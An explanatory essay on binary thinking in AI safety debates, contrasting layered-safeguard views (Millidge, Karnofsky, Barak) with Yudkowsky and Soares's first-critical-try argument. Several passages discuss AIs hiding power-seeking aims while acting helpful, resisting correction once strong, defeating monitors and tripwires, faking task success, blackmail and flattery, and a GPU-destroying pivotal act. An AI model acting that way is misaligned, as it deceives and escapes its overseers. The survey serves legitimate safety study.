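# All-or-nothing thinking in AI safety debates: two outcomes, one solution

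## What all-or-nothing thinking means in debates about AI

All-or-nothing thinking, also called black-and-white or binary thinking, means treating a range of outcomes, measures or opinions as if there were only two. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the range is usually the ways advanced AI could turn out for humanity, and the two outcomes are ruin and triumph. For example, Elon Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2025 that AI would be "either super awesome or super bad" and was "not going to be something in the middle". The quotations come from Muskwiki, a fan site that collects Musk's statements.

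Other all-or-nothing statements concern the remedy. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build something like a mother's instinct into AI, so that it still cares about people once it is smarter than they are. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reported for CNN that Hinton said, "That's the only good outcome. If it's not going to parent me ..." Two other speakers at the conference proposed different approaches. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and Emmett Shear, who runs an alignment startup, wanted collaborative relationships between humans and AI. A conference remark is weak evidence of how a speaker reasons, and Hinton's position is broader than this one. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says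 tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes him as a proponent of more regulation who puts the chance of AI wiping out humans at 10% to 20%.

### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Most of the stark claims are about superintelligence, not today's chatbots.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. People disagree a good deal about which of these it should pursue. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that the word suggests two well-defined things that only need to be lined up. The word doesn't specify whether an AI should follow people's goals, interests or preferences, or what it should do when people want incompatible things. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak defines alignment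 modestly as "robust reasonable compliance" and says it has nothing to do with loving humanity.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* splits any goal of "solving" alignment into six components, including scaling, verification and competitiveness. Scaling is how confident one wants to be that the techniques would also work on more capable models. A developer whose methods work well on this year's systems but offer little assurance about much stronger ones could not accurately answer just yes or no when asked whether alignment is solved.

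An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of this definition can include futures in which nobody dies. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a world where AI takes power away from humans while human welfare rises fast. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would count that world as an existential catastrophe, while plenty of other people would call it a success.

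A person's p(doom) is the single number they give for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, often without defining the catastrophe. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things the number can mean: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, assuming someone does. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that people mix up AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all future value, which the commenter thinks have quite different probabilities. So two people may both answer 30% and disagree about nearly everything, or answer 5% and 50% only because they are answering different questions.

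Some estimates are more careful. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and says that human actions over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, but it refers to a specific event. He doesn't say how the other 50% is divided among possible outcomes, and much of the argument over all-or-nothing thinking is about those outcomes.

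### Four claims that get run together

Someone who complains about binary thinking on AI may be objecting to any of four claims: that there are only two possible outcomes, only one solution, only one decisive moment, or only two camps of people.

The two-outcome claim is that advanced AI ends in ruin or in utopia, with little or nothing in between. A person can describe both extremes without making that claim. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a good case that is "just so unbelievably good" and a bad case that is "lights out for all of us". Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes these remarks as typical of the annihilation-or-utopia view, but taken alone they describe only a best case and a worst case. Musk's remark to Rogan went further because it ruled out the middle. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect an outcome in the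 middle, or perhaps one that doesn't fit on this scale. In Quartz's summary, they ask whether AI might be a normal technology, as important as electricity or the printing press and just as slow to spread through society.

According to the single-solution view, one measure, or one of two, decides whether AI turns out well. The usual candidates are solving alignment and stopping AI development. In the purest form of the view, humanity is doomed until it finds the solution and safe from then on. The wording of a question can imply a milder form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, suggested that instead of asking for p(doom), people ask for the minimum policy that would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. One commenter in the LessWrong thread asked why it had to be a single policy, when several measures might suffice together even if none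 would be enough alone. Another replied that a package of measures is still a policy. That is fair, but the question's phrasing does encourage people to look for one big measure. Barak rejects the view because he thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, so even a failure of alignment would not settle the outcome. Much of the field has also moved away from the view. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a growing reliance on layered safeguards, several imperfect protections that back each other up.

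The claim about a decisive moment is that there will be a first critical try, the first time an AI is powerful enough that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. On this view, people can learn from mistakes made before that point, but nobody would be in a position to learn from later ones.

The fourth claim is that people fall into two camps. Bristow and colleagues describe a caricature in which everyone worried about AI belongs either to "Ethics", which cares about present harms such as bias and discrimination, or to "Alignment", which cares about extinction. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, a post from October 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark instead divides people within AI safety into Camp A, which wants to race to superintelligence safely, and Camp B, which does not want to race at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed a third pair, "Orthodox"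 and "Reform". A reader in *Benefits/Risks of Scott Aaronson's Orthodox/Reform Framing* agreed with six of the statements on one side and two on the other. If opinion about AI had one natural division, these schemes should agree on where it is.

### Holding one claim without the others

None of the four entails the rest, and prominent people hold them in odd combinations.

Musk combines two outcomes with no particular solution. In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, which Zhao summarised for Chinese readers in *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk did not dispute a 10% to 20% chance that AI ends humanity, but said the most likely result was great benefit for everyone. He proposed small remedies, such as having the leading AI companies talk about safety every week or two and having competitors review each other's models. He said people can only reduce the probability of a bad outcome. He also thought it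 unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, which is about when the age of plenty is supposed to arrive. Musk considers that future awesome, though plenty without control is close to what many longtermists would call an existential catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe in a decisive moment but deny that alignment is all-or-nothing in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say alignment need not be perfect for the long-term outcome to be excellent, and that in principle a careful designer could build in some tolerance for error. But they don't think a mostly aligned AI would produce a mostly acceptable world. An AI might act nicely 95 percent of the time in the near future and still bring about nothing good for humanity, and the lessons learned on weak AIs may not carry over to the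 first ones strong enough to be a point of no return. They already accept that alignment is a matter of degree, so pointing this out doesn't rebut their view that the outcome mostly isn't.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, also gives probabilities for existential catastrophe, which either happens or does not. But Greenblatt treats the risk as dependent on how much effort people make. Greenblatt estimates that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a 2026 Transformer article on the state of the field, quotes Greenblatt as saying, "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try."

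Tegmark's post divides people into two camps but describes more than two outcomes. It lists extinction, disempowerment and "1984", meaning a surveillance state, among the reasons for joining Camp B, so a person could join out of fear of dictatorship alone.

### When two categories are enough

A two-way split is often harmless. A forecasting question needs a yes or no answer so that someone can score it later. A legislator with a mixed opinion of a bill still has to vote for or against it. One commenter under Tegmark's post defended blunt summaries in the same way, by arguing that people reasonably reduce a food to "is it poison, or no" because they need to decide whether to eat it.

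The forecasting question can safely have two answers because "extinction by 2100" and "no extinction by 2100" are contradictories, so exactly one of them will turn out true. "Extinction" and "utopia" are contraries, which means they cannot both come true but both can fail to. People go wrong when they start with the first pair and end with the second. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 20% chance and then describes the remaining 80% as the chance that things go well. If pressed, the same forecaster might put 30% on worlds where people survive but an AI, or a handful of people with AI, holds power for good. The chance of things going well was therefore 50% all along, and the forecaster had counted the other 30 points as good outcomes because the scheme had only two categories.

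Losing probability in this way is one sign that a two-way split is a mistake. Another is that the split changes what one ought to do, which can happen even when the two categories cover every outcome. For example, a policy might slightly lower the risk of extinction by handing all advanced AI to a single government. A planner who tracks only extinction will favour it, but one who treats permanent dictatorship as a separate category may not. One can test for this problem by working out the best choice with and without the extra category. If the choice is the same, leaving the category out does no harm.

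Real cases are harder to judge. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter complained that talk of a policy to "prevent extinction" sounds binary, when every policy leaves some probability of extinction and the question does not specify whether 10% or 1% would be acceptable. A reply argued that when someone says a door needs a new hinge, nobody objects that the hinge has only a certain probability of fixing it, and that the yes-or-no phrasing helps people talk about what is broken. A third commenter answered that doors are far easier than the future, and imagined someone in 1920 asking for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. The third commenter is more convincing, at least about forecasting, because people agree on what a working door is and can test it, whereas they have no such agreement about superintelligence and may not get a second chance to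 check. The reply still has a point about conversation, since a plain question about causes can be more productive than an exchange of percentages.

Whether it is a mistake to reduce a question to two options depends on what one already believes about AI. Another commenter in the thread wrote that "either someone builds it or nobody builds it", and concluded that the core policy choice is binary. The commenter had first assumed that human-level AI is reachable, that superintelligence would follow soon after, and that making it robustly safe is impossible in principle. Under all three assumptions, a middle outcome is very unlikely, so the split is harmless. Without the third, a world that builds superintelligence could go well, badly, or somewhere in between, so whether someone builds it no longer determines much about the outcome.

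### What the dispute is about

Critics see all-or-nothing thinking as a recurring bias among both AI optimists and pessimists. In *The rise of AI* (2023), the futurist David Wood warned against binary thinking in a response to an essay by Max More, who had presented AI as an "existential opportunity". In the comments, More disputed the label and denied wanting the benefits of AI as fast as possible without safety measures. Yudkowsky and Soares also deny a version of the charge.

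Defenders of the all-or-nothing view reply that superintelligence is an unusual problem and that two categories describe it correctly. According to Transformer, many people working with AI in the 2010s thought humanity might have to get alignment right on the first try or face extinction, but that expectation has been waning as researchers improve successive generations of models. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, argues that safeguards can evolve along with the models. He also says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. Both sides therefore accept the experience gained with weaker systems, but they disagree about how much of it will apply to superhuman ones.

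Critics and defenders of all-or-nothing thinking disagree on several separate points, and a reader can side with the critics on some and the defenders on others. One is whether people in this debate think in binary terms at all. Psychologists' experiments on binary bias and surveys of experts offer some evidence on this. Another is how value is spread over the possible futures, and in particular whether their values cluster near zero and near one very high value, a claim known as Dichotomy. The two sides also differ on whether the harm would come in a single event or build up over years, and on whether imperfect safeguards add up to real protection or all fail for the same reason. The last, practical disagreement is whether stark messages move the public and governments to act or mainly divide them into opposing camps.

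## The case that it is a mistake: many outcomes and many partial solutions

Critics of all-or-nothing thinking argue that many partial measures can each improve the odds, so even a clumsy, half-successful response might be enough. Some of these critics still think AI could well end in catastrophe.

### Bridges and break-ins

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued against the purest form of the all-or-nothing view, a common unspoken assumption that either alignment is 100% solved or we are 100% doomed. Millidge expects success to look more like a combination of methods, each with known faults, that is much safer than any one of them alone.

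Engineers already build bridges this way. They make a bridge stronger than it should ever need to be and add redundant supports so that it stays up if some parts fail, but they don't try to make it indestructible. Because bridge designers don't usually face an adversary, Millidge adds the example of computer security, where attackers look for weaknesses. Provably secure systems are extremely expensive at best, and a proof about the code doesn't stop someone from tricking an employee into handing over a password. Security teams therefore combine overlapping defences and pay people to attack their own systems.

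Millidge sorts safety measures into alignment, constraint and containment. Alignment measures try to make an AI not want to hurt people, for example by training it on human feedback or by looking inside it for signs of deception. Constraint measures limit how capable it is. Developers can cap its computing power, train it to care only about the near future, or have it choose at random among good actions instead of searching for the best one. Containment measures, such as isolated computers, constant monitoring and tripwires that shut the system down, stop an AI that wants to do harm from doing it. The three types of measure help each other. Many alignment problems appear only at high levels of capability, so constraint makes alignment easier, and a constrained AI is also easier to contain.

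So a proposal can be worth adopting even if someone can describe a case in which it fails, since such a case can be described for every safety measure in use. Millidge would instead ask whether the proposal improves the odds enough to justify the resources it takes, how closely its failures correlate with those of other measures, and whether it covers weaknesses that the others leave open. The answers can change which proposal looks best. For example, a second monitor built from the same model as the first might score very well in tests and still miss exactly what the first one misses, so a mediocre method of another kind could be the better addition.

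This is a good argument against "100% doomed", but it doesn't show that the odds of success are high. The comparisons also make the method look a little better than it is, because bridge building and computer security became reliable through failures that everyone else survived. Bridge builders learned how much margin they need partly from bridges that fell down, and security teams patch their systems after break-ins.

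### The logistic success curve

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, made a related case in a 2023 post called "Success without dignity". The title is a response to Yudkowsky's phrase "Death with dignity", which meant that humanity was doomed but should at least put up a good fight. Karnofsky replied that humanity might put up a terrible fight and still be fine. He said he still felt pretty good about the post in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

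His argument depends on the "logistic success curve", a phrase from Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by MIRI. The curve plots the probability of success against the quality of humanity's response to AI. It is shaped like a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Each equal improvement in the response multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, a reform that doubles them adds about a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of success. If they start even, the same reform raises the probability from 50% to 67%, a gain more than 160 times as large.

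Karnofsky placed humanity in the steep part because he thought the outcome depended on several questions nobody could yet answer. He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the field working on misaligned AI would hardly grow and would make no surprising discoveries. Ordinary training might produce roughly human-level AIs with no ambitions of their own. Those AIs might help find a way to align stronger ones with little extra effort, or produce evidence of danger so clear that governments impose strict rules. They might also fix so many security holes that people could contain even very capable systems.

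Karnofsky listed three main reasons why this might not work. AI might pass human level too quickly, human-level ability might come with dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned AIs might do damage that a much larger number of aligned ones couldn't prevent. He thought each was less than 50% likely, but the combined risk could still be high. If each had a 40% chance, independently of the others, there would be a 78% chance that at least one was true. The remaining 22% is still consistent with his claim, which was only that success without much effort is a real possibility.

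His conclusion about what to do is more controversial. People who think only a miracle can save us tend to value buying time and recruiting geniuses. If we are in the steep part of the curve, duller work also matters, such as better security, safety standards, and a good reputation with regulators.

Even if safety effort achieves nothing below some threshold, small steps are still worth something to people who don't know where the threshold is. Suppose survival requires some amount of effort between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely. Each extra unit then adds one percentage point to the chance of survival. Small steps lose their value only for someone who is confident that the threshold is far beyond anything we are likely to reach. Some people do think this. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, described pessimists who think survival takes a hundred different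 things, of which humanity is doing maybe half. So the disagreement is largely about how hard the problem is, and only partly about whether there is a threshold.

### Karnofsky's position since 2025

Karnofsky has changed his terms more than his view. In 2023 he placed humanity on the logistic curve, but he now uses "logistic success curve" to mean the threshold model, which he rejects. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tried hard to understand that model and failed. As far as he can tell, it assumes that an AI must ruthlessly maximise something, so it either maximises exactly what we want or kills us all. He thinks AIs could be more like people, who have plenty of ugly drives and mostly do useful work anyway. An AI that fakes success on a coding task is misaligned, but it isn't trying to take over the world. In a few months, millions of such half-aligned workers could produce far more safety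 research than humans ever have.

He also described a private document from early 2025 called "Less Dignity, More Hope". He saw less dignity because even moderate attempts at regulation had met fierce hostility, and more hope mostly because technical progress was going better than he had feared. The interview's summary puts his odds of a good outcome at roughly 50/50 even if humanity stays reckless, which is where a logistic curve is steepest.

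Karnofsky's fullest recent statement is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post about Anthropic's rules on which safeguards its more capable models need. He led the rewriting of those rules, and says his goal is generally "to reduce risk on the margin". He no longer believes in a single "risk line" that a company could watch for. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of novices using its models to make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule to stop when the models become dangerous would be very hard to apply when the evidence is this unclear.

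The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version abandons many of the company's earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. This shows a weakness of thinking at the margin. Each step may add only a little risk, and somebody else would probably take it anyway, so a developer can justify a long series of steps that it would never have agreed to all at once. Karnofsky replies that if Anthropic slowed down alone, its rivals would be delighted and carry on. He isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and his wife co-founded it. But he doesn't claim that voluntary measures are enough, and he sees no way to bring the risk down to a low level without government policy.

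Boaz Barak gives a shorter version of the graded view in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026). He writes that models are becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### Alignment as upkeep

Nate Sharpe attacks the idea of a single solution more directly in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* (2025). A category mistake is a confusion about what kind of thing something is, like asking what colour Tuesday is. Sharpe thinks alignment has no final answer and is something people have to keep up. Sharpe imagines a team at an AI company publishing a paper called "Alignment is All You Need", which solves the problem once everyone implements it. Sharpe thinks expecting this is like expecting a paper to solve geopolitical stability.

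Part of the reason is that, as Bristow and colleagues argued, there is no well-defined thing to align AI to. Sharpe adds that leaving the choice to a majority or to the developers wouldn't settle it, since majorities sometimes oppress minorities and AI developers are a small and unusual group. We also couldn't trust a very capable AI to work out the correct morality for us unless we already knew it was aligned. *The problem with the word alignment* argues that the alignment problem is itself poorly defined, because people lump together several problems, including preventing takeover, making an AI's reasoning intelligible and preserving human agency. Someone could solve one of these without solving the others.

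Sharpe's other reason is that people, AIs and their surroundings all keep changing. Parents never finish adjusting to their children. Couples who agreed about everything when they married may have to renegotiate twenty years later, and central banks keep intervening because nobody has found a way to prevent recessions permanently.

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on the post asked why an automated system that was good at all this managing and negotiating wouldn't itself be the solution. This is a fair objection, because a problem that needs constant upkeep can still have a one-off solution if someone can build a system that does the upkeep. A room's temperature needs constant correction, for example, but installing a thermostat solves the heating problem.

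In *alignment is infinite*, Kaarel Hänni argues that nobody can solve alignment permanently, at least not with a fixed method, because new ways of thinking will keep raising problems that people can't analyse in advance. A bright person in 1900, for example, could hardly have foreseen the internet and learned to manage it. On Hänni's view, even an AI guardian would have to keep working on alignment indefinitely. But Hänni separates this endless problem from smaller, finite ones, such as ending the present period of high risk. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* also aims at something narrower than permanent harmony. One of its two main goals is to avoid a takeover flagrantly contrary to what designers and users intend. It makes sense to talk about solving a problem like that, just as a diplomat can prevent a war without solving geopolitics. Sharpe's argument therefore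 works much better against people who expect a permanent fix than against those who want to get through one particular danger.

### Systems that nobody can correct

Upkeep also requires that people can still step in after a mistake. If an AI could resist every change, people could no longer renegotiate anything with it. Sharpe admits to struggling to keep two ten-year-olds aligned, despite being considerably smarter and more powerful than they are. Sharpe's practical answer, in the companion piece *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, is to pause frontier work until safety, governance and verification catch up. AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities across all domains. Hänni wants a ban. Both deny that anyone can finish aligning AI, yet both support a policy that people usually associate with the stark view.

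In *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), Millidge draws on engineering to address recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI repeatedly makes itself or its successors more capable. Millidge imagines a world whose space agencies try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle and never steering it. Turbulence pushes the rocket slightly off course, it misses by millions of kilometres, and physicists conclude that spaceflight is impossible. They are right that their method can't work, but real rockets reach Mars by measuring their errors and correcting them on the way.

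An AI developer would likewise need sensors, such as tests that detect when the AI's values drift, and controls, such as further training, that reliably push the values back. The developer would also need to define the target values and correct errors quickly, since a long enough delay can make a controllable system uncontrollable. Millidge suggests pausing the AI after each round of self-improvement to test and repair it, which might be practical if a round takes weeks or months.

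Millidge agrees with the classic pessimists that getting an AI's values exactly right once, in advance, is "almost certainly doomed", but they disagree about whether that is the only option. Steering works on a rocket because a rocket can't resist it. Pessimists worry about an AI that has the wrong goals from the start and accepts correction only while it is too weak to resist. Millidge replies that a mostly aligned AI should want the pauses for correction, or at least not fight them, but this assumes that the first version came out mostly right. Some errors, such as launching the rocket at the ground, happen too early for steering to fix.

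Millidge (2025), in *Do We Want Obedience or Alignment?*, favoured public constitutions for AI over obedience to whoever controls it. In later forum comments, under the name beren, Millidge says they would rather have the world ruled by a being with the morality of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a randomly selected human. But Millidge also calls alignment "a high bar" and says we will ultimately need minds more saintly than any living person, a much more demanding standard than the one in the 2023 post.

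### Time, and safeguards that fail separately

All of these arguments depend on having time to notice and fix errors. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that events had falsified old charts showing AI going from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein and beyond almost at once. By mid-2025 researchers had had about two and a half years with models that were smart enough to be worth studying and too weak to take over. This is good evidence about the approach to human level, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. In early 2026 Barak saw a possible upward bend in the growth of capabilities, as AI began to speed up its own development.

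Extra time also helps only if people can see the errors. Karnofsky himself suggests that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to make no attempt to take it. The AI could be helpful and honest for years while people put it in charge of more and more, and its behaviour would look the same as that of an AI that didn't want power.

The case must also assume that the safeguards won't all fail together. In a 2023 post, Millidge accepts that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break every layer at once, but argues that it wouldn't know which defences it faced and could set off an alarm by trying to find out. Karnofsky, in the document he discussed with 80,000 Hours, imagines himself as an AI plotting a takeover while three other AIs watch him and someone probes his brain, and thinks he would feel pretty hopeless. He grants that some level of superintelligence could get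 around all of this, but hopes to have got plenty of useful work out of weaker AIs by then. Safeguards can also fail together without an AI defeating them, because a company in a hurry may skip the testing, the monitoring and the pauses all at once.

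## The case for the stark view: one chance and no partial success

The case for partial measures assumes that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that assumption fails for superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky gave most of the reasoning in "AGI Ruin", a 2022 list of arguments, and both presented it to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

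Neither of them thinks the problem is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also said he would accept a powerful AI that did one vital job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks current methods fall far short of even that standard, and that AI researchers won't get the unlimited retries that scientists normally rely on.

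### The first critical try

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides AI development into a before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and an after, when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. Engineers can test their ideas only before AI becomes that powerful, but the ideas have to work afterward, on the first try. There might be no second try because, to use Steven Adler's example in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a misaligned superintelligence could spread across the internet like a virus, and then nobody could unplug it.

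The book's online supplement, which a commenter quotes under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares the problem to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could let Bob play dictator of your town first, to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI too weak to take over also has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals.

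Researchers could try to get around this by reading the AI's mind, or by fooling it into thinking it had real power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how the AI thinks and how its thinking will change as it becomes more capable. The theory would get its first real test when the AI could betray the researchers. Engineers sometimes succeed without a real test beforehand, for example with space probes, but only when they understand very well what they are building.

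AI companies mostly see no such dividing line. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases models in steps and watches what happens. OpenAI adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

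Barak, who works at OpenAI, applies this to Bob. The *non-review* and his comments under it describe many generations of Bobs, who start as interns, become managers, and perhaps run a real town and then a province before anyone makes them dictators of the world. For the betrayal to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. Barak expects growing failures along the way. He grants that people might explain them away, but says humanity would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

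*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar point using companies. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft as if it were a tool, but Microsoft can't take over the world either. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu expect AIs to spend time in this middle range too, where people can still observe problems and fix them. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics who say their work will destroy the world.

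Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. In the book's online answers, they guess that machine intelligence has thresholds but don't rely on that guess, and the AI that causes the catastrophe in the book's story isn't far beyond human level. Yudkowsky has also used the example of a city raising a dragon. Whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, it eventually becomes able to burn the city down, and the citizens then find out whether what they learned from the hatchling still applies.

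He is right about this. Gradual progress gives people more to learn from, but there will still be a first AI, or first group of AIs, that could win. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so we don't know whether it matters how fast they grow. This is true but doesn't remove the problem.

However, a first try isn't necessarily likely to fail. One commenter under Barak's post pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try but, unlike him, thinks people can learn something about it from earlier experiments and failures. The chance of success depends on how much changes between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, and how much of that change people can foresee.

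Yudkowsky once illustrated this with numbers. Suppose two dozen things change, and researchers notice 12 in an early form and think of another 6 in advance, leaving six surprises. If each surprise has a one in five chance of being fatal, independently of the others, humanity has about a 26% chance of surviving all six. That rises to about 94% if each has a one in a hundred chance of being fatal. Nobody knows the real number of surprises or how dangerous each would be, which is why both sides can reach such different odds from the same argument.

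The possibility that an AI is hiding something makes the stark view more plausible. Another commenter imagined AIs that learn to conceal their aims at one level of ability but can take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could study only the AIs that were bad at hiding, and these might differ in important ways from the ones that hid well. This is a better argument than the dragon one because it gives a specific reason why the lessons might not carry over. But it works only if an AI that can hide its aims before it can take over would leave the takeover to a later model, and Barak thinks a model is unlikely to identify with its successors enough to do that.

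### Why partial alignment might not give partly good results

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another of the book's online answers, explains why Yudkowsky and Soares expect little good from a partly aligned AI. They object to treating alignment as a single scale, because many different motives could produce the same good behaviour today, when an AI has few options. A superintelligence would have far more options. They think people would flourish only if the AI's favourite outcome, among all those it could reach, included flourishing people.

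Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a superintelligence that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close could surely get the last value right too. The example shows that they treat the parts of a good future more like numbers to be multiplied than numbers to be added, so that a zero anywhere makes the whole product zero. If the parts were added, an AI that left out one of ten equal parts would lose only a tenth of the value.

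A more hopeful idea is that an AI might pick up millions of preferences from its training, including a faint one for free people getting what they want, and that even a millionth of the universe would be plenty for us. Defenders of the stark view reply that preferences interfere with each other. Humans who love nature might still alter it by eliminating the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter us too. Even without such interference, an AI could interpret "what people want" in many ways. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might also count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

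Some critics answer that people do care a little about what weaker creatures actually want. They say humans kill cows because it helps them achieve something else, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. This shows that a mind can have a weak concern of roughly the right kind. But the evidence comes from one species with a long history of living in groups, and people still kill cows despite this concern, which gives little reassurance that a similar concern in an AI would protect humans.

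The two sides also disagree about what counts as partial success. If humanity lived happily on a millionth of what it could have had, Yudkowsky and Soares would consider that a tragedy on a cosmic scale, while someone who mainly wants people to survive would be delighted. So the claim that there is no partial success depends partly on what one hoped for, though Yudkowsky and Soares think even that outcome is unlikely.

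They concede that the target isn't quite as narrow as a complete list of human values, because designers could in principle make an AI that wants to do what we mean without having to spell it all out. They think this is unrealistic with today's methods, in which developers grow AIs through training and don't understand the result. They also think it matters more that an AI lets people correct it. The partial-alignment argument is much weaker for an AI that still accepts correction, because people can retrain it and work on its flaws, perhaps with its help. The argument therefore applies mainly to AIs that nobody can correct any more, and anyone who doubts that we will reach that point with the flaws still in place can also doubt the conclusion.

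### Can anything count against the theory?

Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the theory makes no testable predictions about the AIs we have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange preferences, just as evolution produced humans who like ice cream. They say friendly behaviour is weak evidence against this, because developers repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could be just as suspicious of a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies. The co-worker might be planning to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without some specific sign of it.

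Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in an AI's network directly, so it is more like a child's upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone thinks lending at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. Barnett and colleagues think the book's examples of bad behaviour, such as chatbots that blackmail people, flatter them or praise Hitler, closely resemble human misbehaviour. A commenter under the essay replied that this isn't much comfort, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous as well.

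The complaint about evidence is partly right. An argument about an unprecedented situation can still be good, and it would make no sense to wait for human extinction to confirm this one. Yudkowsky and Soares can also reasonably give more weight to bad behaviour than to good, because a chatbot that blackmails people after its makers trained it to be helpful shows that the training didn't do what they intended. But that failure falls far short of showing that AI would kill everyone, and a theory that has passed few tests deserves less confidence than the book's title expresses.

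One sympathetic commenter under Barak's post said the companies' plans would be more plausible if developers got failures on their own safety tests down to nearly zero, or fully explained how GPT-2 Small, a tiny and old language model, works. Neither would probably change the commenter's overall view. Another commenter, who was also worried, warned against aiming for zero because researchers would mistake a falling failure rate for progress. Barak calls the outlook "anti empirical", which is understandable, because if good test results may only mean that the problem has become harder to see, no test before the critical point can reassure anyone much.

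### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer who builds an AI that is safe because it is weak doesn't stop anyone else from building a strong one. He wrote in 2022 that a sponge is very safe too, but building one wouldn't prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later. He guessed that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too.

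He concluded that the first developer would have to use its AI for a pivotal act, a single intervention large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example was destroying all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that AI runs on. He said he didn't advocate this and had picked it to show roughly how much power such an act would take. Any AI that could carry out such an act would be powerful enough to be very dangerous, so developers couldn't avoid the first critical try by sticking to weak systems.

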